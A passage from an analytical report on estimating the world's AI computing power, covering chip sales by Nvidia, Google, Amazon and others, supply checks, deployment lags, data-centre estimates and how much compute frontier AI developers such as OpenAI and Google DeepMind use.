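| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Reported revenue, and its own count of chips | Prices, and the mix of generations |
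| Amazon | 221,000 | Its own count of Trainium2s | Timing within the period, and other models |
| Google | 976,000 | Broadcom's revenue | Google's share, and the mix of TPUs |
| AMD | 226,000 | A few statements about AI revenue | Ordinary processors in the same revenue line |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Analysts' counts | No disclosure to test them against |

Epoch AI ranks its Amazon estimate as its least certain because the evidence is indirect, but that explanation fits the method it used before Amazon's disclosure. For 2026, the estimate probably still belongs near the bottom, because nobody outside Amazon has a firm count of Trainium3s.

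The estimate for Nvidia needs to be the most accurate because Nvidia sells so much more than the others. The estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips was almost 80% too high, an error of about 0.7 million H100e, but the 7% shortfall in Nvidia's total was a larger error, at nearly 0.9 million H100e.

### Could the industry have made that many chips?

Nearly every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and a process called advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. Few companies supply either, so total supply limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data describes a check of chip counts against this limit for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch multiplies its chip counts by the memory and packaging each chip needs, adds an allowance for parts lost in manufacturing, and dates the result about eight weeks earlier, since manufacturers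 use the parts before they sell the finished chips. It also adds chips that companies had made but not sold, including about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

On this calculation, the four companies' chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, and about 87% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips. A large undercount is unlikely, because more than about 11% more chips would have needed more memory than the industry produced.

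A large overcount would be hard to explain too, at least for late 2025. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three main memory makers, had sold out for the year, so somebody must have bought what they made. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies left 36% of the memory supply, about $2.65 billion, unaccounted for. Chinese companies may have bought it, since they were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export restrictions began at the end of December. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

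The check is too coarse to settle the Blackwell discrepancy. Another 460,000 Blackwells would need roughly $1.3 billion of memory at $15 a gigabyte, and about $3.5 billion of the 2025 memory supply is unaccounted for, so either count would fit within that supply.

Epoch's packaging estimates also agree fairly well with those of outside analysts. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch estimates 81,000 and Global Semi Research 80,000, while JP Morgan's figure of 96,000 covers all of Broadcom's customers. This agreement is useful support, although the analysts may have used some of the same company statements. Supply is also uncertain, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and Epoch has to draw a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the components data describes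 the annual results as more reliable than the quarterly ones.

### Dividing the chips among owners

A nowcast for one developer requires knowing where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners starts with Nvidia's regular statements that its largest customers account for about half of data-centre revenue. Epoch assumes that these statements refer to the final buyers, not server manufacturers.

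Nvidia has changed which companies it counts in that half. For most of 2025, it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the five hyperscalers' share to roughly 60%. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant the top five such customers. Although Nvidia's two figures are similar, they imply that the five companies' share fell, from about 60% to 53% in Epoch's model.

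To divide the total among the five, Epoch uses estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and at Omdia, a research firm. These mostly cover 2024, so Epoch adjusted them for 2025:

| Owner | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch uses capex to help estimate a company's share where analysts' figures are old or missing, as it did when it raised Meta's share. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, which would suggest a share of around 6%, but a larger fraction of Oracle's capex goes on equipment, so Epoch settled on 7–8%. That implies Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About half of them would have gone to the Abilene site, which seems reasonable for its largest project. Because Epoch used capex to adjust these shares,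 the ownership figures for Meta and Oracle are not an independent test of a capex-based nowcast.

Amazon's and Google's shares are the least certain of the large ones, because both companies were also buying more of their own chips and might have cut back on Nvidia's. A steep cut is unlikely, because the press reported in January 2025 that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. However, customers later cancelled or delayed some of those orders.

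The chips of some smaller owners are easier to count directly. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch uses the power each type of chip draws to estimate that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Epoch counts xAI's chips by adding up the computing power at the company's two large sites in the Memphis area, which came to about 550,000 H100e at the same date.

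Epoch assigns every TPU made up to the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. This rule no longer works for TPUs because Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them directly from Broadcom, with about a gigawatt due in 2026. Epoch calculates that a gigawatt would be around 600,000 chips, the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, which the rule would wrongly count as Google's.

### Smuggled chips

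US export controls prevent Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but smugglers have taken many there. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is larger than the total of about 400,000 H100e that Epoch estimates Chinese customers have officially bought in Nvidia chips since 2022.

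Smuggling doesn't change Epoch's count of the world's AI chips, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold the chips to their first buyer. It only makes the recorded owner and country wrong. Epoch assumes that no smuggled chips came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most known cases involve server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia. It subtracts the smuggled chips from the "other owners" category.

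Trade statistics offer some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling matters little for a nowcast of a US developer but could matter a great deal for a Chinese one, since the median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's total.

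### The world total and how fast it is growing

The companies that Epoch tracks had sold about 20 million H100e of computing power by the end of 2025, about half of it (more than 10 million) in that year. They had also sold about 20 million physical chips, but the two figures match only by coincidence, because many slower old chips offset the faster new ones. Nvidia made about half of the chips and accounted for over 66% of the computing power. The total leaves out several smaller designers, which Epoch thinks add less than 10%, and includes chips that owners have retired.

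The growth rate of computing power sold each quarter is easy to confuse with the growth rate of all computing power sold so far. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The cumulative stock can grow at a very different rate. If sales stayed flat at 10 million H100e a year, a stock of 20 million would still grow by 50% in the next year.

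Published descriptions sometimes confuse growth in the stock of computing capacity with growth in quarterly sales. Epoch fitted its trend of 3.3 times a year since 2022 to quarterly sales, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the figure in a way that sounds like growth in the stock. The later figure of 2.5 times a year replaces it mainly because it leaves out the surge of 2023.

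The stock of AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch's November 2026 comparison with inference capacity. This is close to the growth in sales, as expected when sales have risen at a steady rate for some time and most of the stock is recent.

Extending the sales trend gives a rough estimate of the current total. Sales were about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If they have grown by 26% a quarter since then, or 2.5 times a year, sellers delivered about 22 million H100e between January and September 2026. That would bring the total to about 42 million by the end of September and about 53 million by the end of December.

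Individual quarters can differ widely from this trend. TPU shipments were about 1 million H100e in both the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then 2 million in the third. Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of July. Sales may therefore have been below the trend in the first half of 2026 and could be well above it now. Epoch sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

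The sales count also gives a rough test of the capex method. If the five hyperscalers bought 71% of 2025's sales, matching their share of the world's AI computing power, they acquired more than 7 million H100e. Their capex was about $443 billion. If 57–80% of that went to AI, it would have bought 7.4 to 10.4 million H100e at the GB200's full cost of $34,000 per H100e. The two results are compatible, but the capex range is so wide that they were likely to be.

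## When purchased chips start working, and how far ahead construction can be seen

Many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Some were still at server manufacturers, and others were in data centres waiting for power, cooling or installation. A nowcast therefore has to allow for the lag between a chip's sale and its first use.

### From a booked sale to a working chip

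Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD book revenue on delivery, often to a server manufacturer that builds the chips into servers or racks and ships them to a cloud company. The cloud company then connects the racks to power, cooling and networks, and tests them before anyone can use them. There is little detailed evidence on how long this takes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

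CoreWeave has disclosed the most about how long chips take to start working. In early 2025 it reported three months between buying a GPU and earning money from it. By the end of the year it reported weeks for more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips, but it counted only from when it got access to finished data-centre space, which excludes any time the chips spent waiting for the building. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the difference between the two figures.

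Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave's lag shrank from one quarter in the first half of 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year, partly because of the cost of leaving chips idle. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the fourth quarter, enough for about 125,000 Blackwells. At $30,000–40,000 each, buying them a full quarter early would have left roughly $4–5 billion of chips unused. With the shorter lag, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and was running 781,000 of them, or 92%.

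Microsoft has also shortened its "dock-to-live" time, from a GPU's arrival at the loading dock to its first use by customers, by nearly 50% in its largest regions in the year to June 2026, according to BTW Media. Microsoft did not give the time in days. The measure excludes any delay before the hardware arrives, so halving it doesn't halve the whole lag.

New chip generations can instead lengthen the lag. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. The share of sold chips that were running was therefore unusually low in the first half of that year. Epoch AI knows of no comparable trouble with the GB300. It also argues that buyers eventually stop ordering chips they can't install, so continued strong sales suggest that no severe backlog had built up. This argument applies to last year, but not to the last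 few months or to Vera Rubin racks, which are too new.

### Why a few months matter so much

If the stock of sold chips grows by a factor g each year and every chip starts work L years after its sale, then

share of sold chips running = g^(−L)

The stock of purchased chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that rate, 79% of the stock is running if chips start working one quarter after purchase, and 62% if they take two quarters. If the stock were growing only 20% a year, 96% would be running with a one-quarter lag, and estimators could almost ignore the lag.

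Epoch AI calculated the 2025 figures below from its sales data. The 2026 figures extend the sales trend of 2.5 times a year.

| Lag | Running at end of 2025 (H100e) | Running at end of 2026, on trend (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None (all chips sold) | 20 million | 53 million |
| One quarter | 16 million | 42 million |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 33 million |

With the same lag, a company whose stock of chips is growing faster will have a smaller share of them running. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock of chips grew 3.7 times in 2025 and Meta's 2.8 times. Epoch applied the same range of lags to both and estimated that about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of the year, against 74% of Meta's.

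A single average lag can also give the wrong total when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch gives the extreme example of two-thirds of chips waiting a year while the rest start work at once. Suppose cumulative sales have tripled in a year, from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. The chips now running are a third of the 20 million, which is 6.7 million, plus two-thirds of those sold by a year ago, which is 4.4 million, for a total of 11.1 million. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give 6.7 million. Using the mean lag of eight months gives 9.6 million, which is still 13% too low. Both estimates are too low because recent sales are so large that the quickly installed part of them outweighs the delayed part of earlier, smaller sales.

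The error is small for less extreme delays. If half the chips took half a quarter to start running and half took two quarters, using the average delay would undercount the running stock by less than 2% at current growth rates. A problem that delays everyone at once, like the GB200's, is more serious because it changes the average.

### Retired chips

Owners also retire chips, and sales totals do not subtract them. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, many of them low-powered models, and Epoch AI assumes that it retired about half of them the next year. Epoch assumes no retirements in 2026, because demand for older chips remains strong. It also reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which gives owners a good reason to keep old chips running.

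Power shortages are a reason to retire older chips such as H100s. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of 1,210 H100s. Replacing H100s with GB200s could therefore raise a site's computing power by about three-quarters without more electricity.

Even so, retirement makes little difference to the world total for now. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up less than 6% of the computing power sold. Retiring all of them would change the estimate by much less than an extra quarter of lag would. Older chips make up a larger share of physical chips, and retirement would matter more if growth slowed.

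### Estimating chips from the outside of a building

Researchers can use data centres to count working chips without assuming a lag. Epoch AI finds large sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then estimates how much power each one can use. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The generators usually run on diesel, so they need air-quality permits, which list how many there are and how powerful each one is. Many sites have enough generators to cover their peak demand, but the largest ones increasingly do not.

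Nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates the power of the computers. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by another ratio, which Epoch usually sets at 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, gives the power of the whole facility. Server specifications then convert IT power into a number of chips, and their speed gives the total in H100e:

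chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. At peak, a GB200 accounts for 1,833 watts of server power, or about 2,090 watts including this other equipment. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so an estimate based on a site's electricity use would be too low.

The cooling model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, almost exactly what a permit stated. It based this on images showing seven cooling towers with two fans each. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so a safer guide is its broader finding that about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

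Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

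Epoch often also has to infer which chips a site uses. It assumes that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier, so the estimate still depends on the deployment lag. Mistaking GB200s for H100s would understate a site's computing capacity by more than 40%, even if the estimate of its electrical power were exact.

### The example of Stargate Abilene

Oracle rents the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to OpenAI. In its work on chip owners, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. But if the chips are GB200s, that much power should support about 710,000 H100e.

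The likeliest explanation is that 590 megawatts is the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI compared six sources on Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and settled on 147. Four buildings at 147 megawatts come to 588. Treating 590 as facility power makes the numbers fit:

- 590 megawatts ÷ 1.4 = 421 megawatts of IT power
- 421 megawatts ÷ 2,090 watts = about 201,000 GB200s
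- 201,000 × 2.53 = about 510,000 H100e

The date is doubtful too. Epoch AI's timeline for the site shows only 250,000 H100e on 24 March and 510,000 on 23 May. When a site opens in stages this large, a two-month error in the date can double or halve the estimate.

By late November, Epoch AI put Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100e, or 1,237 H100e per megawatt. This is within about 2% of what the server specifications imply, so Abilene seems to hold as many chips as its power allows. The ratio of 864 is not good evidence that real sites hold fewer chips than their power allows, or that a GB200's full cost should rise from $34,000 to $39,000 per H100e.

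CoreWeave's accounts provide a better test of the conversion, because the company disclosed both chips and power. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all the GPUs were H100s or H200s, for which the server specifications give 1,454 watts each. The two figures differ by about 1%, assuming that CoreWeave reports IT power, as companies that rent out computing usually do.

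Epoch AI also multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 by Abilene's 864 H100e per megawatt. The result, 734,000 H100e, is close to its main estimate of 781,000, but if 864 is a facility-power ratio, the agreement is partly luck. A better check treats the two chip generations separately. CoreWeave had about 249,000 H100e in older chips, and the 490 megawatts it added in 2025 would supply about 596,000 more if all of it powered GB200s, for a maximum of about 845,000. The estimate of 781,000 is reasonable, since some of the chips CoreWeave added that year were probably Hoppers.

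### How much of the world the site data cover

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its site data covered 46% of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The data includes 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Many of the missing data centres are probably smaller than 100 megawatts, which attract less attention but could have a large combined capacity.

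The coverage figure comes from dividing the sites' computing power by a total derived from chip sales, so scaling the sites up to 100% would return the sales estimate without independently checking it. Site data are more useful for a developer that relies on a few very large data centres, such as xAI, provided the tenants are known, but cloud companies often keep secret who rents a site and how much of it.

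### Signs of capacity one or two years ahead

Computing power comes online only when the chips and a powered building are both ready. Some signs of new capacity appear years earlier, but the earlier signs tend to be less reliable.

| Sign | How long before chips run | How often plans slip |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a grid connection | Often several years | Most requests in Texas look speculative |
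| Lease signed but not begun | Up to about seven years at Microsoft | No published rate |
| Construction under way | About one to three and a half years | 26% of projects due in 2025 were late |
| Chip order | A few months to more than a year | No published rate |
| Roof finished | About five months | Longer if cooling or power is missing |

In June 2026, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros reported in the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of connection requests from large users, mostly data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. They consider 311 gigawatts of the requests to be phantom projects, since developers can apply before securing financing or ordering equipment. They take a project more seriously once it has at least two of three things: land, a definite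 source of power, and permits.

A site without a grid connection may still be ready on time, because developers can generate power on site, but on-site generation has its own delays. Oracle said in June 2026 that its New Mexico campus for OpenAI would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029, because the site's generators need a new gas pipeline and federal regulators had opened a full review of it.

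**Construction.** GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over one year to about 3.6 years. Cleared land, which satellites can detect, is the earliest sign that an outsider can see directly. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but postpones the date if cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then.

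A site in New Jersey that the developer DataOne built for the neocloud Nebius shows why this rule is needed. In March 2025 the plan was to have 100 megawatts by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but images from mid-December showed workers still installing the cooling for the second 25 megawatts, so only about a quarter of the planned capacity was running.

Published estimates of delays disagree sharply. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late and expected 30–50% of those due in 2026 to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Only 5 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction when Sightline reported in February. A satellite analysis covered in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* put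 about 40% of US sites due in 2026 at risk of finishing more than three months late. Knuhtsen and colleagues reject such figures. In the six months to June, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that other companies build for tenants.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sightline compares progress with developers' announced dates, including optimistic ones from newcomers, while SemiAnalysis had already discounted those dates in its forecast. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecast, and an unchanged forecast may still be wrong. Late deliveries from other companies reduced Microsoft's capex only a few months later. Announced dates need a discount, but applying a 30–50% delay rate to the hyperscalers' own buildings would probably be too pessimistic.

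In June 2026, Epoch AI's data implied that six sites would have at least 700,000 H100e by mid-November. In late November, Epoch estimated that four of them were close to or slightly above their projected levels: Colossus 2, Abilene, Amazon's New Carlisle site and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The other two, Meta's Prometheus and a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, were not among the five largest, which puts them below 637,000 H100e. Prometheus had supposedly passed that level in May, so Epoch must have revised its estimate down. The Cedar Rapids site had no working chips in May and was due to reach 990,000 H100e in November, so it may be late.

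Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun totalled $92.7 billion in June 2025 and $329.1 billion a year later. Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high* reports that the company added $132.5 billion of these leases in one quarter. The leases start between Microsoft's 2027 and 2033 financial years and run for one to 20 years.

The total is hard to convert into computing power. BTW Media notes that Microsoft does not disclose how much of the total starts each year, how much power the sites will have, or how many of the leases depend on conditions that may not be met. A longer lease also raises the total without adding capacity. Microsoft expects its capacity to roughly double in two years, or grow about 41% a year, while the value of these leases grew more than 250% in one year. The leases are good evidence that Microsoft plans to keep expanding,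 but they are little help in estimating how many chips it will be running at the end of 2027.

Companies rarely publish their chip orders, so most of the evidence comes from the press and suppliers. Broadcom's comments on Anthropic's TPU order gave roughly a year's notice of about a gigawatt of capacity, and the order identifies the chip, unlike a lease. But customers can cancel or delay orders, as some did with Blackwell racks because of overheating.

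Even a firm order can take a long time to become working computing power. Epoch AI cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200s, or about 1.01 million H100e, for Abilene. That phase was still unfinished in April 2026, and the site reached that capacity only around November.

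## How much of the world's AI computing power each frontier developer uses

A count of working chips does not show who uses them. Anthropic rents most of its chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so the cost of buying them is in those companies' capex. Anthropic itself spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), citing the company's IPO prospectus, puts its bill for compute and infrastructure for the same period at $8.95 billion.

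OpenAI also rents its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026. Google and Meta own their chips but divide them among several uses. Both run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and adverts people see, and Google also rents chips to cloud customers. Anyone estimating frontier compute at these two companies has to work out how much of the company's known fleet goes to its frontier developer.

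Epoch AI has estimated the computing power available to five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
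| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Chip counts at two sites |

When Epoch AI announced the data in September 2026, it gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of 615,000. All five figures include chips that a developer is paying for but not using.

### OpenAI from its electrical power

Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into H100e depends on which chips it had, since a megawatt gives 690 H100e with H100s and 1,210 with GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold worldwide a few months earlier, excluding models made for China. It also assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips, because OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year contracts.

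The calculation divides the added power among chip types in proportion to how much power the chips sold of each type would draw. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of the new power would be assigned to the 1,500-watt chip. The calculation then converts each type's power into H100e using the same method as for a single data centre.

OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. Its total would have reached about 1.3 million H100e if all the new power had gone to H100s, or nearly 2 million if it had all gone to GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million implies that roughly two-thirds of the new power went to Blackwell chips. A longer deployment lag would mean more of the older Hopper chips and a lower total.

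The interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million also allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a 10% chance that they describe whole facilities instead of IT equipment.

### OpenAI from its cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the second figure by the price of renting a chip for a year gives OpenAI's average number of chips during 2025. The number in December was much higher because spending rose throughout the year.

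To get a year-end rate, suppose that spending grew at a constant percentage rate and that each year's total was g times the last. Then

year-end rate = year's total × (g × ln g) ÷ (g − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For OpenAI, g is 16.3 ÷ 6.8, or 2.4, and the multiplier is 1.5. By the end of December, OpenAI was therefore spending at a rate of about $24.5 billion a year. The last step is

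H100e = year-end rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's median estimate from the cloud bill is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Assuming steady growth, that median corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour.

Anthropic's accounts provide a test of the year-end formula. Press reports put its 2024 compute spending at $2.5 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for 2025. The formula gives a year-end rate of $11.9 billion from these figures.

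The quarterly figures give nearly the same answer. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, so they must have been about $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. That leaves $2.9 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, so the first quarter came to about $3.35 billion. The average of the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $12.5 billion a year, and the formula's result is only 5% lower.

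The formula would be less accurate for a company whose growth was uneven. If OpenAI's spending grew as fast during 2025 as its power capacity, which rose 3.2-fold, its year-end spending rate was $27.5 billion, 12% more than the formula gives.

OpenAI's annual accounts offer a weaker check on its reported cloud bill. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that, according to audited accounts, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That amount is about the same as the bill, but it may include payments for other things and leaves out OpenAI's other suppliers.

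The power and cloud-bill estimates differ by 6% for the end of 2025 but by about a third for the end of 2024, when the cloud-bill estimate is 506,000 H100e and the power estimate is 384,000. The close match in 2025 is therefore probably partly luck. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for specific dates, so Epoch doesn't have to guess how OpenAI's spending changed within the year.

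### Rental prices

The assumed price has a large effect on the result. At a spending rate of $24.5 billion a year, OpenAI could rent:

| Price per H100e-hour | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| $1.30 | 2.15 |
| $1.60 | 1.74 |
| $2.00 | 1.40 |
| $4.50 | 0.62 |

A SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses, put three-year rentals at $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. Adjusted for speed, all four cost between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, so a company that signed its contracts early could be paying well above the 2025 survey prices.

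In 2026 prices rose instead. Spot prices (for chips rented without a long contract) went up by more than 40% between February and July, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (Dwarkesh, 2026). Large AI companies may pay much more than the spot price because they need big, secure clusters. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the 2025 survey price.

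Using the wrong year's price can give an implausible answer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, according to a SpaceX filing from May quoted in Willison (2026). At $1.60 per H100e-hour, that payment would cover 1.07 million H100e, about three-quarters of SpaceX's capacity at the two sites in mid-2026. But the contract covers only Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. At Google's price, the same payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, which is much more plausible.

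Higher prices affect new contracts first. Most of OpenAI's older capacity is probably still on its original terms, so an estimator needs to know when a developer signed its contracts as well as how much it spends.

### Google DeepMind's part of Google

No one outside Google has a power figure or a cloud bill for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI starts with Google's working chips and estimates DeepMind's part of each half of the business:

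DeepMind's compute = operational fleet × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing power mainly runs Gemini models for business customers, because Google counts most of that work as cloud. Its share of Google's internal computing power is used for research, training and consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot.

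| Input | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimated from chip sales |
| Share of chips running | 69% | 55–88% | Estimated from an assumed lag |
| Cloud share | 50% | 45–55% | Disclosed by Google as "around half" |
| DeepMind's part of cloud | 35% | 20–61% | Guessed |
| DeepMind's part of internal use | 57% | 40–81% | Guessed |

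The first two inputs give an operational fleet of about 3.42 million H100e. The other three give DeepMind's share:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Taking 46% of 3.42 million gives 1.57 million H100e, close to the median of 1.58 million from Epoch's simulation. The 90% interval for the 46% share is wide, at 32% to 67%, partly because Epoch assumes that the two guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction.

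The estimate of DeepMind's total depends far more on guesses about its share of Google's internal and cloud use than on the cloud share Google disclosed. Changing the cloud share from 45% to 55% moves the total by only about 5%. Changing DeepMind's part of internal use from 40% to 81% moves it from 1.3 million to 2.0 million, and changing its part of cloud use has about the same effect. Google also did not specify whether the cloud share it disclosed was of computing power, electricity or dollars.

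Some evidence supports both guesses. The cloud half of Google's computing power was probably no more than 2 million H100e. Epoch thinks serving Gemini to businesses took less than 1 million of that, because Anthropic led this market and probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers.

The best evidence about the internal half is an accounting line called "Alphabet-level activities", which Alphabet describes as mainly shared AI research and development. It was $16.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI's research and development costs were $19 billion. Google's own chips are also cheaper than rented Nvidia ones, perhaps costing less than $1 per H100e-hour. Epoch takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research and development, which would be more than half of the internal fleet.

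SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of all Google's computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own figure that half of it goes to internal uses, because training would take up 80% of that half and leave little for consumer Gemini, Search, Maps, self-driving cars and an advertising business about as large as Meta's.

### Meta's recommender systems

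Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and describes this share as rough. It adds only about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity, because Meta's large cloud contracts were just beginning. CoreWeave's accounts, for example, imply that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year with CoreWeave in early 2026.

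Recommender systems use much of the rest. Meta trains its largest ones on thousands of GPUs, and they use the transformer, the same basic design as language models. These systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has a strong reason to keep allocating chips to them.

In early 2025 Meta told investors that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business", which includes recommenders, and not to generative AI. More than half of Meta's chips could still have been for frontier models, because core business also includes all of Meta's non-AI capex. Suppose 70% of capex was for AI and core business took 51% of the total. The 30% that was not for AI would all count as core business, so recommenders would get only 21% of capex. Generative AI would get the other 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending.

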